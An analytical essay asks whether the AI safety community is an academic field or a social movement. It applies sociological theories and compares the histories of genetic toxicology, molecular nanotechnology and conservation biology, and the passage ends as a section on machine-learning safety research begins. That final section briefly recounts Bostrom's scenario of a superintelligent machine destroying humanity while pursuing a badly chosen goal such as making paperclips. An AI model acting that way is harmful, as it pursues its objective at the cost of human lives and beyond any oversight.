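# Is the AI safety community an academic field or a social movement?

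## What would make AI safety a field, and what would make it a movement

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, policy staff and campaigners who contribute to this effort and see it as a shared task. Its members work in AI companies, universities, charities and government bodies. Some of them call the community a field, like toxicology, and others call it a movement, like environmentalism.

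The same writer often calls the community both a field and a movement. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht (2025) advised the community's funders against trying to organise the general public. In his subtitle, "the field" is summoning spirits that it cannot control. Two sentences later, "the movement" yearns for a different way forward, and he means the same people. In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made the opposite case ("normies" are people outside the subculture). Its subtitle refers instead to an "AI safety field" that may need a broader base "to get what it wants".

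Some of this is loose usage, though Leicht does draw a real distinction between a popular movement and a "narrow elite movement" that can change its policy requests quickly, and he assumes the elite one already exists. The Transformer subtitle is harder to dismiss as loose usage, because fields have problems to solve and don't usually have demands that more supporters would help them win. The choice of word also matters to people outside the community, because a claim that competent rivals have tried and failed to refute deserves more trust than one repeated among allies. A funder would also support a discipline differently from a campaign.

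### Where the community came from

The AI safety community's oldest institution is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. The rationalist community, a network of people who try to reason better, grew around his essays and the forum LessWrong and took up his worry about machines more intelligent than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought that worry to general readers in his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. Much of the AI safety community's early talent and money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The community has therefore long had ties to the AI companies it criticises. When a survey asked 17 prominent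 AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

### A field: colleagues who control each other's reputations

In everyday speech, a field is any subject that people work on. The sociologist Richard Whitley gave the word a fuller meaning in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), which is still listed under "Foundations" in the University of Arizona's *Sociology of Science, Knowledge, and Innovation Comprehensive Exam Reading List* (2026). Whitley treated each science as a way of organising work. *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (Foss, 2007) explains that Whitley borrowed from contingency theory, which holds that the right structure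 for an organisation depends on its circumstances. For a science, these include whether its members have model problems, with model solutions, to work from.

A science differs from a firm in how its members control one another. A university or laboratory pays the scientist's salary but can rarely judge her results, so colleagues elsewhere do. They decide whether a result is competent and whether it matters for their own work, then build on it or leave it alone. Their judgements form her reputation, which employers and funders rely on when they award jobs and grants. A scientist who wants a career therefore chooses her problems and methods with those colleagues in mind. Whitley calls this arrangement a reputational work organisation.

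*Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, which applies Whitley's ideas to the measurement of research performance, argues that every field must have some skills of its own. These skills keep outsiders out and let members compare results by their importance to common goals. Physicists and economists have a great deal of control over reputations, and they sometimes move into fields that have less control and therefore looser borders. Excluding outsiders may be unintended, and it sometimes holds knowledge back. It also gives a field authority outside its borders, because practitioners can appeal to the consensus of specialists only where the specialists agree on acceptable methods.

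Whitley explained the differences between sciences largely by two variables. Mutual dependence is how much scientists need one another's results and approval. Task uncertainty is how unpredictable research results are and how much colleagues dispute their meaning and importance. A science with high mutual dependence and low task uncertainty will look like physics, with common techniques and a fairly clear ranking of problems. Where scientists depend little on one another and cannot agree on what a result shows, rival schools can coexist for decades.

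By this standard, the AI safety community is a field to the extent that its members use methods outsiders must learn before contributing, and that researchers with a poor reputation among their peers lose jobs and grants. When a grant-maker picks people for their devotion to the cause, whatever other researchers think of their work, reputation among peers matters less. A community open to amateurs can still be a field, though one with limited control over reputations, like many respectable fields.

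### A movement: a network, a conflict and a shared identity

Scholars long used the term "social movement" without agreeing on what it covered, applying it to revolutions, sects, political organisations and single-issue campaigns. In *The concept of social movement*, Diani (1992) compared the definitions of leading American and European theorists and found that they agreed more than they had supposed. He combined their definitions into one, in which a social movement is a network of informal ties among people, groups or organisations who are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity.

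A movement is a network, so a single organisation such as the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is not a movement itself, though it may belong to one. A movement also needs a shared identity. A coalition of convenience lacks this, because its partners cooperate on one issue and need not feel that they belong together afterwards. A protest against a motorway also lacks it, unless the protesters see the protest as part of something wider.

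Diani's definition does not require protest, hostility to established institutions or a loose internal structure. Churches played a key role in the American civil rights movement, as did local trade union branches in the British peace movement, and under some conditions even a bureaucratic lobby or a Green party can be part of a movement. Factions can quarrel and still share an identity, provided that members see themselves as being on the same side and others see them that way too. This identity can outlast public campaigns and sustain a movement through years with little public activity.

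The fact that most members of the AI safety community write papers and memos, and only a few march, therefore doesn't settle whether the community is a movement. It clearly has informal ties, since Transformer describes prominent people who speak at the same conferences and share donors. It plausibly has a shared identity too, since both insiders and outsiders readily speak of "AI safety" as a group of people. Conflict is more doubtful. Alberto Melucci, one of the theorists Diani reviews, held that a movement needs an adversary that claims the same goods or values. The obvious adversaries are the companies that build advanced AI, but they employ many of the community's researchers.

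Charles Tilly, another theorist in Diani's review, defined social movements more narrowly. In 1984 he described a movement as a sustained series of interactions between people in power and people who claim to speak for a constituency without formal representation. The challengers publicly demand a change in how power is distributed or used, and back their demands with public demonstrations of support. Tilly's later and better-known definition has three parts. The challengers run a campaign, meaning a sustained public effort to press claims on authorities. They draw on a repertoire of familiar actions such as meetings, marches, petitions, pamphlets and statements to the press. They also publicly display worthiness (for example, through sober dress or the presence of clergy), unity (matching banners), numbers (signatures and filled streets) and commitment (willingness to stand in the rain or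 risk arrest).

Tilly treats the social movement as a historical invention that took shape between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and by his definition a group that makes no public claims is not conducting one. His definition and Diani's therefore give different answers about the AI safety community's early years. A network of people who shared donors, worries and a sense of being on the same side, but mostly argued among themselves and in private meetings, could already have been a movement by Diani's definition if they were party to a conflict, though not by Tilly's. AI safety does have an unusual example of Tilly's constituency without formal representation, since people not yet born have no vote and a good part of the concern about human extinction is on their behalf.

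### Research programmes that meet resistance

Whitley described sciences as working systems, and Diani described movements as taking their conflicts to society at large. New research programmes fit neither description well. Their supporters organise and campaign, but they do so to win the good opinion of other scholars. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) called such efforts scientific/intellectual movements (SIMs) and defined them as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community.

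People in AI safety knew of the theory early. In July 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel for the institute's website and began by summarising it. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, lists six features:

- A SIM has a more or less coherent programme for intellectual change, and its core participants consciously work towards it.
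- The practices at the core of the programme are contentious, because they depart from what others in the domain expect of good work.
- A SIM is political, since its success would redistribute attention, power and other scarce resources among scholars.
- It exists through organised collective action. Similar thoughts in separate heads do not make a SIM.
- It lasts for a limited time.
- SIMs vary in aim and scope. Some raise a neglected topic, some bring a new theory or method to an old one, and some try to redraw the boundaries between fields.

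Contention is the most important part of this definition. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, points out that people whose ideas meet no resistance don't need a movement and are doing normal science, the routine research of an established discipline.

Frickel and Gross add four propositions, one about when a SIM emerges and three about when it succeeds. All four describe what is likely, other things being equal, and the evidence for them is case studies that include failures.

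A SIM is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints against the main intellectual tendencies of their day. Breaking with the mainstream can damage a career, and Frickel and Gross argue that the hope of prestige does not explain why anyone would do it. People need a genuine grievance, and those with secure posts and established reputations can act on it at less risk. One of their examples is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the sociologist Talcott Parsons gave rise to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life. Newcomers to a field can also bring grievances. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a commentary on the theory, mentions the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not do justice to their experience.

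The beginning of AI safety fits this proposition badly, because Yudkowsky held no academic post and had no standing among AI researchers. If Frickel and Gross are right, his complaint should have made little headway in universities until people of higher status took it up. Their proposition may therefore explain the community's entry into academic research better than its origin.

Once a SIM exists, its success depends on resources. The basic ones are money and opportunities to publish, but it also needs jobs, prestige and organisations. *R5* records the claim that members must eventually hold secure academic positions if the SIM is to succeed. The SIM also needs people of lower status to carry out routine studies and run conferences. Prestige is scarce because only a limited number of intellectual positions can hold attention at one time, and a group that monopolises it can deprive its competitors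 of it. The AI safety community is an awkward case here too, because philanthropists and companies have paid for much of its work. It is not yet clear whether a post at a company or a charity can do for a research programme what a professorship did for earlier ones.

A SIM also does better the more access it has to places where its members can meet possible recruits over a sustained period. Frickel and Gross call these places micromobilisation contexts. Their examples are laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments, especially those with graduate programmes. An advocate who gains influence in one can recruit the people around her.

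The remaining proposition concerns framing, which means presenting ideas in terms of what a chosen audience already cares about. For a SIM, the audience is the scholars in the field or fields it wants to change. Its members tailor the programme to how recruits see themselves as thinkers, state what the group stands for, tell its history, including its founders, and distinguish it from its competitors. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* remarks that one might unsympathetically call all this a marketing campaign.

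### A question of stage as well as kind

A scientific/intellectual movement (SIM) lasts for a limited time, then either turns into something else or disappears. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel pointed to two periods when new fields seem to have appeared in clusters. Social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, and in the 1970s universities began to create degree programmes in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies. Concept Cartography's online glossary entry on SIMs lists the forerunners of gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies as examples. While any of these groups was still developing, asking whether it was a field or a movement would partly have meant asking how far along it was.

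Under this theory, not every movement is a young field. A campaign to stop companies from building a certain kind of machine, for example, would not become an academic field by succeeding. *R5* lists the differences that Frickel and Gross see between SIMs and social movements. SIMs are smaller, and most people never notice the changes they seek. Their members risk their professional reputations, whereas members of some social movements risk prison or death. Their leaders tend to have high standing among their peers, and they pursue contentious goals through ordinary means such as articles and appointments.

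The question of whether AI safety is a field or a movement combines two separate questions. The first is what stage it has reached, meaning whether established researchers have accepted its research programme or still resist it. The second is what kind of community it is, meaning whether its members are trying to change what researchers think or what companies and governments do. Researchers could come to accept the technical work as ordinary computer science even as the political conflict over AI intensified.

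*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to Frickel and Gross's phrase "general theory". It argues that their four propositions describe conditions that help or hinder a SIM but give too little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced the outcome in a particular case. If so, a match between AI safety and the four conditions would only be suggestive. Frickel and Gross also use social processes to explain why ideas are accepted, and set aside whether the ideas are true. In the interview, Frickel rejected the common belief that the best new ideas drive science. He said that winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them, and that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient". His example was climate change, where the deniers organised first and the scientists, with better data, had to learn to do the same. If both sides of that dispute needed organisation,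 then evidence that AI safety's founders deliberately set out to recruit, fund and persuade does not show whether they are right.

### An objection to the whole distinction

Neil Fligstein, who studies organisations, and Doug McAdam, who studies social movements, would reject the choice between a field and a movement. Their paper *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011) argues that scholars who treat movements and organisations as separate types of thing hide what the two have in common. In both, groups compete for advantage by securing the cooperation of others. Their unit of analysis is the strategic action field, an arena whose participants know of one another and share some understanding of what is at stake, who has power and which tactics are acceptable. "Field" here does not mean an academic discipline; a market is a field, and so is an office within a firm. Each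 field has incumbents, whose interests its rules tend to favour, and challengers, who can usually describe an alternative but conform most of the time and wait for an opportunity. Many also have governance units, such as trade associations or accrediting bodies, which oversee compliance with the rules and generally protect the incumbents.

Two of their observations apply well to AI safety. The first is that arenas are nested, so the same person can be a challenger in one and an incumbent in another. A safety researcher may have little influence at a machine learning conference but a lot in discussions of the community's own grants. The second is that an arena's borders change with the issue. The roughly 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States do not ordinarily compete as one group, but a bill that threatened the tax status of them all would unite them for the duration of the fight.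 Similarly, a proposed law on AI can bring together people who work on quite different problems and temporarily make them look like a single movement.

This is a good reason not to expect one label to fit the whole community at all times, but a weaker reason to give up the labels. Researchers who judge each other's experiments and campaigners who judge each other's loyalty are both engaged in strategic action, but judging experiments tends to catch errors and judging loyalty does not. Anyone deciding whether to believe a claim about AI needs to know which kind of judgement it has been through.

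### Five questions

The definitions can be applied by turning them into questions about what a group does. Two questions come from Whitley's account: who decides whether a claim is good, and who provides money and jobs. All these sociologists care about how people join. Frickel and Gross differ from Diani and Tilly on whether the goal is knowledge or changed conduct, and on who the audience is. The answers are clear for physics and for the American civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s.

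| Question | Physics | The American civil rights movement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a claim is good? | Other physicists with the same training, who referee results and try to use them | Leaders and participants, then the courts, legislators and voters they hope to convince |
| Who provides money and jobs? | Universities, laboratories and public funders, largely on physicists' advice | Churches, members and donors; most participants earn their living elsewhere |
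| How do people join? | Through a doctorate and published work | Through a church, a college or friends, and by taking part |
| Is the goal knowledge or changed conduct? | Knowledge | Changed conduct: an end to segregation and to the denial of the vote |
| Who is the audience? | Other physicists | Governments, employers and the public |

Even these cases combine features of a field and a movement. Physicists campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945, and lawyers for the civil rights movement presented psychological research on segregated schoolchildren to the Supreme Court. In each case, though, we can tell which activity was the main one and which relied on authority gained elsewhere. The physicists who spoke against the bomb had authority because of their scientific work, which other scientists had judged.

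Mixed answers to the five questions do not necessarily make a group hard to classify, because the questions are not equally important. Medical researchers want to change how doctors and patients behave, but medical research remains a field because other researchers still judge the evidence. The same is true of what the political scientist Peter Haas called an epistemic community, a group of experts who advise governments but judge one another's work. A group can take money from philanthropists, recruit through friends and press for new laws, and still be a field if its members can lose arguments to better ones and lose reputation as a result. If agreeing with the cause protects members from this, the group is not a field, even if it has journals, conferences and doctorates.

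## Genetic toxicology and molecular nanotechnology: one new field accepted, one refused

In the late 1960s a group of American geneticists warned that everyday chemicals might be damaging human genes. Within ten years they had built a science, genetic toxicology, to find out which ones. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which molecule-sized machines would build objects with every atom in its planned place. Chemists rejected his programme and used the word "nanotechnology" for their own work. Both efforts began with a forecast that most specialists thought premature, and both had organisers who raised money, recruited colleagues and spoke to the public. Comparing them is one way to find out what turns a campaign for an idea into an accepted field.

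Frickel (2004), in *Chemical Consequences*, reconstructed the rise of genetic toxicology from archives, published documents and interviews with the scientists. He published the book a year before he and Neil Gross published their general theory of scientific/intellectual movements (SIMs), so a good fit between the theory and this case is not independent evidence for the theory. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, discussed molecular nanotechnology alongside several other fields. He was working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that funds AI safety, and wanted lessons for its grants, so he chose his cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research as it stood in 2016. He studied only bioethics with much care, and warns that his impressions of the other fields are more likely to be mistaken.

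### What geneticists knew by 1955

A mutagen is anything that changes genes. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson, working at the University of Edinburgh, discovered that mustard gas is a mutagen. For the next two decades geneticists used mutagenic chemicals as laboratory tools, much as they used X-rays. A few also worried about exposure outside the laboratory. Most mutations are harmful but recessive, so a person usually has to inherit the defect from both parents to suffer from it. Damage from a chemical could therefore spread through a population for generations before anyone noticed, and the standard tests for poisons would not detect it.

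In 1950 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Lederberg thought chemicals might be as serious a problem as the careless use of radiation. Most of their colleagues disagreed or took no interest. At a conference in Princeton in 1960, the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein proposed ranking chemicals for testing by how much of them people took in, and named caffeine as a leading suspect. The microbiologist Sol Goodgal objected that there had been "too much said today on too few facts". Lederberg answered that nobody would do anything about the problem unless scientists, at least, became excited about it.

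Requests for institutional help went no better. Muller spoke to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1962 with little effect, and the geneticist Frits Sobels had the same experience at the World Health Organization a year later. Alexander Hollaender was in a stronger position as director of the Biology Division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which employed 450 people at its peak and trained scientists from several continents. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for Oak Ridge, wanted research on radiation. Universities, chemical companies and two scientific societies all turned Hollaender down.

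Geneticists commonly knew the main facts about chemical mutagens by about 1955, so Frickel rejects the explanation that the field arrived late because scientists had not yet learned enough to act. The larger change in the 1960s was in who would pay for the research. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) had made the public anxious about pesticides, and the Atomic Energy Commission was encouraging its laboratories to diversify. In 1961 almost all the work at Oak Ridge was nuclear and used the Commission's money. By 1969, 14 per cent was non-nuclear work for outside funders, mostly on health and the environment. That year the government also established the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which became a second center for research on mutagens.

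### The Environmental Mutagen Society

In 1966 fifteen members of a genetics panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) met to discuss the problem. Their chair, James Crow, wrote a report, which the NIH's director twice declined to publish. In 1968 Crow published it in a public-interest magazine, *Scientist and Citizen*, under the title "Chemical Risk to Future Generations". He warned of a "genetic emergency", in which many people would take in a supposedly harmless compound before anyone realised it was highly mutagenic. He asked for a database of chemicals, better tests, routine testing of new and existing compounds, and the monitoring of people at risk.

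Hollaender and a small group of colleagues founded the Environmental Mutagen Society early in 1969. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. Its 24 officers and councillors were mostly established scientists in middle age. Thirteen worked for government institutions, and all those in universities had tenure. Industrial laboratories supplied about a sixth of the early members, but no chemical or drug manufacturer was represented among the leaders. Frickel suggests that people with secure jobs could afford to campaign, and that their standing made success more likely. Hollaender also had time, because organising scientists was now his job. Oak Ridge had kept him on to run symposia and international activities after he stepped down as director in 1966.

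The society did much of what university departments do for an ordinary discipline. Departments train new researchers and give them posts, but genetic toxicology developed in federal laboratories, which exist to work on problems, so its founders had to train people in other ways. In 1970 they helped to arrange a course on testing at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for about twenty senior people from industry and government, and the next year a longer workshop at Brown University for specialists and technicians. Oak Ridge housed a registry of published findings on mutagens. The journal *Mutation Research*, founded in 1964, added three sections between 1973 and 1976, two of them for reviews and test results in genetic toxicology. Frickel counted fewer than two conferences, courses, new societies and similar events a year from 1964 to 1968, then an average of about thirteen a year until 1976.

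Researchers also needed a quick way to tell whether a chemical was a mutagen. The biochemist Bruce Ames developed the best-known test in the early 1970s. It uses bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them making histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. The researcher spreads the bacteria on a dish with too little histidine, adds the chemical and counts the colonies that appear. Each colony descends from a bacterium in which a mutation has repaired the defect, so a count well above the usual number indicates a mutagen. Researchers can add an extract of rat liver to imitate how the body might change the chemical. The test takes days and costs little compared with an animal study.

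According to Distillations, a history of science podcast, the test made Ames a hero of the environmental movement, but he later argued that concerns about chemicals were overblown. People on both sides of that argument could still use his test.

### A customer in government

The society's members also helped create demand for their results. In 1971 Senator Abraham Ribicoff held hearings on "Chemicals and the Future of Man", where three members testified that federal policy required no testing for mutagens. Ribicoff then asked the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture whether their food safety standards were adequate, and sent their replies to the society for its opinion. One of the three witnesses, Samuel Epstein, had already helped draft the first version of the Toxic Substances Control Act. When Congress passed the act in 1976, it included mutagenicity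 in the EPA's testing requirements for new chemicals. In Frickel's view, this created a formal market for genetic toxicologists' knowledge.

Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book for a medical journal, credited genetic toxicology to talented and committed scientists, with help from new money, new laboratories, environmental activism and government interest. Some of this outside help came from the scientists' own efforts, though Allen's account makes it sound like luck. They persuaded senators that mutagens were a reason to regulate chemicals, and they offered the training and tests that regulation would require, although they did not cause the environmental movement or the budget cuts at Oak Ridge.

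### Campaigning that looked like service

Almost everything the society did resembled ordinary service to science and government. It ran courses, supported a registry and gave opinions when senators asked. Its founders announced in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals that they wanted more research on the mutagens people encounter in daily life, especially any that might threaten public health. Most of the leaders did not publicly side with environmental campaigners, and they often criticised parts of the environmentalists' agenda as irrational. But one scientist told Frickel in 1997 that the society was more "an environmental advocacy group" than a place for molecular biology.

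Frickel calls the effort a scientists' social movement because its members were trying to change how their colleagues worked and what they felt responsible for. They wanted geneticists to take up applied research when basic research had more prestige, and to share the study of mutations with toxicologists. The label is open to dispute because Charles Tilly's definition of a social movement requires public displays of support, and these scientists relied on testimony, committees and articles. They also had regular access to the people they hoped to persuade. The effort better fits Frickel and Gross's later idea of a scientific/intellectual movement (SIM), though its members were unusually interested in changing the law.

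They described the evidence differently to different audiences. The biologist Matthew Meselson told fellow specialists that they understood the molecular basis of mutation well enough to start meaningful testing. Hollaender told radiation biologists, whom he wanted to recruit, that there was very little hard data on chemicals. Both statements were defensible, since scientists understood how mutations arise but had almost no direct evidence that these chemicals harmed people. An audience that heard only one would still have had a poor idea of the evidence.

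Frickel also finds that Crow, Lederberg and the human geneticist James Neel all hoped to rescue a non-racist form of eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity, from its association with the Nazis. Talking about protecting the gene pool from pollution was a much more acceptable way to express this older interest in the genetic future of the species.

Genetic toxicology began with alarm about inherited damage to future generations, but by the 1980s its researchers were more concerned with the causes of cancer, since many chemicals that cause mutations also cause tumours. The institutions, jobs and tests remained and served this new purpose. Frickel also stresses that genetic toxicology never became a self-contained discipline. It drew its members from many departments and did not control its own market for doctoral graduates, which gave it less power over careers than physics or economics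 has. He counts it as a modest success, somewhere between a new discipline and a failure.

### Drexler's programme for molecular machines

Drexler published his first paper on the subject in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, while he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins according to genetic instructions. He argued that if chemists learned to design proteins, they could use them to make better molecular machines, and eventually to build complex structures with atomic precision.

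He reached a much larger audience with *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers" that could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He raised the prospect of cheap manufacturing and machines that repair human cells, but also warned of "grey goo", self-copying machines that might escape and consume the living world. That same year, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology, and it began holding research conferences in 1989. He did not publish his detailed technical case, *Nanosystems*, until 1992. Drexler later worked on AI safety at Oxford University, so this is also part of the AI safety community's history.

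Muehlhauser suggests that early advocates of molecular nanotechnology hurt their field's chances partly by writing for the public before they had done much technical work. Chemists resented seeing an idea without scientific backing get more attention than their own research, and some suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of the mainstream sciences from which they might have recruited. Chemists responded with boundary work, which means arguing about what counts as real science to keep some people out.

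His evidence for this last step is thin. The detailed examples come from cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Biologists who studied the effects of cold reportedly kept cryonicists out of their professional societies and threatened to boycott a supplier of storage vessels. These stories come from a cryonicist, who may be biased, as Muehlhauser notes. For nanotechnology, he relied partly on private conversations with early advocates, who had their own reasons to blame the chemists. He is also unsure whether any of these mistakes made much difference.

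### How chemists kept the name

In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, and requested nearly half a billion dollars for its first year. Its planners defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). This covered a lot of work that chemists, physicists and materials scientists were already doing, such as making fine particles, coatings and carbon nanotubes, so researchers could apply for the money without having any opinion about assemblers.

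Chemists also had a practical reason to keep their distance from Drexler. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that researchers should give up some technologies, including self-copying nanomachines, because they were too dangerous. Researchers asking Congress to fund work such as better coatings did not want to answer questions about "grey goo", the scenario in which such machines multiply out of control.

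The dispute peaked in an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had argued for the Initiative in Congress. *Chemical and Engineering News* published it on 1 December 2003. Smalley had claimed two years earlier that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would not all fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together to react without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make, and asked what chemistry would work without water. Drexler said that machines could hold reactive molecules in position and press them together. Smalley thought this ignored how chemical reactions happen, and ended by accusing Drexler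 and his followers of frightening children.

Two days later President George W. Bush signed an act that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The act gave a legal basis to the Initiative, which already existed, although Muehlhauser credits Bush with creating it in 2003. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final act provided for a study of molecular self-assembly instead. In self-assembly, which chemists already practised, molecules arrange themselves into structures. Muehlhauser quotes the journalist Ed Regis, who wrote in 2004 that Drexler's critics had landed what might be "a decisive one-two punch".

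### The four propositions applied

Genetic toxicology meets all four of the conditions that Frickel and Gross proposed, and molecular nanotechnology meets them only in part.

| Condition | Genetic toxicology | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| High-status intellectuals with a complaint | **Yes.** Muller, Lederberg and Hollaender were leading figures in the sciences they wanted to change | **Weak.** Drexler was at the start of his career; the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supported him but had no authority in chemistry |
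| Access to resources | **Yes, from the mid-1960s.** Federal laboratories, public grants and senior posts | **Weak.** Mostly philanthropy; the large federal budget went to other work |
| Places to meet recruits over time | **Yes.** Oak Ridge, the training courses and the society's meetings | **Partial.** Foresight's conferences, but few university laboratories |
| Framing that suits the scholars concerned | **Yes.** Separate arguments for geneticists, toxicologists and cancer researchers | **No.** It appealed to technologists and the public, and offended chemists |

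The scores are less conclusive than they look. Researchers who win acceptance also gain funding and posts, so the resources in the second row are partly a result of success. The first condition also doesn't explain the timing, because Muller and Lederberg had both the status and the complaint by 1950, nearly twenty years before an organised effort emerged. Molecular nanotechnology, by contrast, emerged with hardly any high-status support in chemistry. The propositions work better as a list of things that help than as an explanation of why one programme succeeded and the other did not.

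### What separated them

Hollaender met with refusals, but his position let him keep asking until circumstances improved. He knew officials in Washington and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, whose committees helped with the society's training courses. Drexler had to persuade chemists without running a chemistry laboratory, and they had little to lose by ignoring him.

The availability of tests may have mattered more. Toxicologists could run the Ames test on a food dye and publish the result even if they doubted that mutagens threatened future generations. Chemists who fully agreed with *Engines of Creation* still could not build an assembler, or even a part of one that would settle the argument. Some steps towards Drexler's goal were possible, such as spelling out IBM's name with 35 xenon atoms, which the company's researchers did in 1989. But people could do that kind of work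 without adopting his programme, and most of those who did it had not adopted it.

Regulators and manufacturers also needed to know which chemicals were mutagens, whether or not they shared the geneticists' larger fears. No agency had a comparable need for answers about assemblers. Bioethics, Muehlhauser's main case, also met an outside need. New treatments and research scandals in the 1960s raised moral questions that American doctors largely declined to take up. Philosophers, theologians and others worked on them at new institutes, funded mainly by foundations, and were ready when courts and government commissions wanted advice. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and bioethicists had written the textbook. Muehlhauser estimates that 10 to 20 million dollars from early funders played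 a major part in this.

A ready customer can make an idea look stronger than it is. Muehlhauser thinks that neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics after the 1930s, may have succeeded mainly because it benefited large companies and rich people, who could pay to spread it. He doubts that its methods would work as well for ideas without such backers. Research that might show that wealthy AI companies should slow down is one example. He finds that the usual methods of building a field, such as fellowships, conferences and professorships, often work. But he chose his cases partly by whether good histories of them existed, and failed fields attract fewer historians, so his sample probably makes the methods look more reliable than they are.

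Genetic toxicologists also made public claims before they had results, so such claims separate the two cases less neatly than Muehlhauser's account suggests. Crow wrote of a genetic emergency when there was almost no direct evidence of harm to people, and his colleagues repeated the warning to newspapers and Congress. The two groups differed more in whom they offended. Crow and his colleagues were established geneticists asking other geneticists to apply what they already knew, whereas Drexler's supporters told chemists that the future of chemistry lay in a programme most chemists thought impossible.

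### Whether the better idea won

Many scientists would give a simpler explanation, that scientists accepted the idea that was right. Chemicals do cause mutations, and nobody has built an assembler. Muehlhauser allows that doubts about feasibility may entirely explain the slow growth of molecular nanotechnology. Frickel rejects this kind of explanation, as the previous section described, and he has a strong argument in the case of genetic toxicology. The evidence that chemicals cause mutations was nearly as good in 1955 as in 1969, so it cannot explain why the field took off in 1969. The most frightening claim, about lasting damage to the human gene pool, was also still unproven when senators and agencies acted on it.

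But this argument concerns timing, and merit may still explain much of the difference between the two fields. Hollaender's organising would have achieved little if the chemicals he warned about had not caused mutations in the laboratory. Organising also did not protect every part of the programme. The field came to focus on the link between mutations and cancer, which researchers could study directly, while concern about the genetic emergency faded.

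The merits of molecular nanotechnology are still in dispute. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do, and recommended experiments. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when, if ever, it might arrive. Chemists had therefore refused the programme without showing that it could not work. This was not necessarily unfair, since scientists cannot work on every idea that nobody has disproved, and Drexler was asking them to accept a great deal in advance. Part of his 1981 paper has done well under other names. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, the first step Drexler had proposed, but this does not show that assemblers would work.

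Merit seems to have counted most where people outside the campaign could easily check a claim. Two cases cannot establish this, and the successful one also had better-placed leaders and more money. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel said that we learn little from case studies about the wider conditions in which SIMs arise, and that he would like to see comparative studies. Still, an outsider cannot infer whether an idea is true from its acceptance or rejection without knowing what the people who judged it could test.

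### Conservation biology: a field with an open mission

Genetic toxicologists presented their campaign as service, but other scientists have been franker about their aims. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé described conservation biology as a "crisis discipline", whose practitioners often have to act before they have all the facts. He said it was related to ecology as surgery is to physiology. The article also listed the field's underlying values, including that the diversity of species is good and has value apart from its use to people. He and his colleagues founded the Society for Conservation Biology that year, and the society launched its journal in 1987. Universities later created degree programmes and professorships in the field.

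Soulé kept the values separate from his claims about how species and ecosystems behave, such as that very small populations are more likely to die out. Another biologist could share his wish to save a species and still show that he was wrong about how many animals it needed. Soulé also risked less by stating the mission openly than Hollaender might have, because many of the biologists he addressed already cared about wild species and no manufacturer had to accept the results. But conservation biologists have continued to argue, often in their own journal, about how far a scientist can campaign for a policy before people stop trusting her data.

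## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the entry into machine-learning conferences

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that a machine far more capable than people might destroy humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In his best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Even AI researchers who took the warning seriously had little to test, because no such machine existed. Chemists had faced much the same difficulty with Drexler's assemblers.

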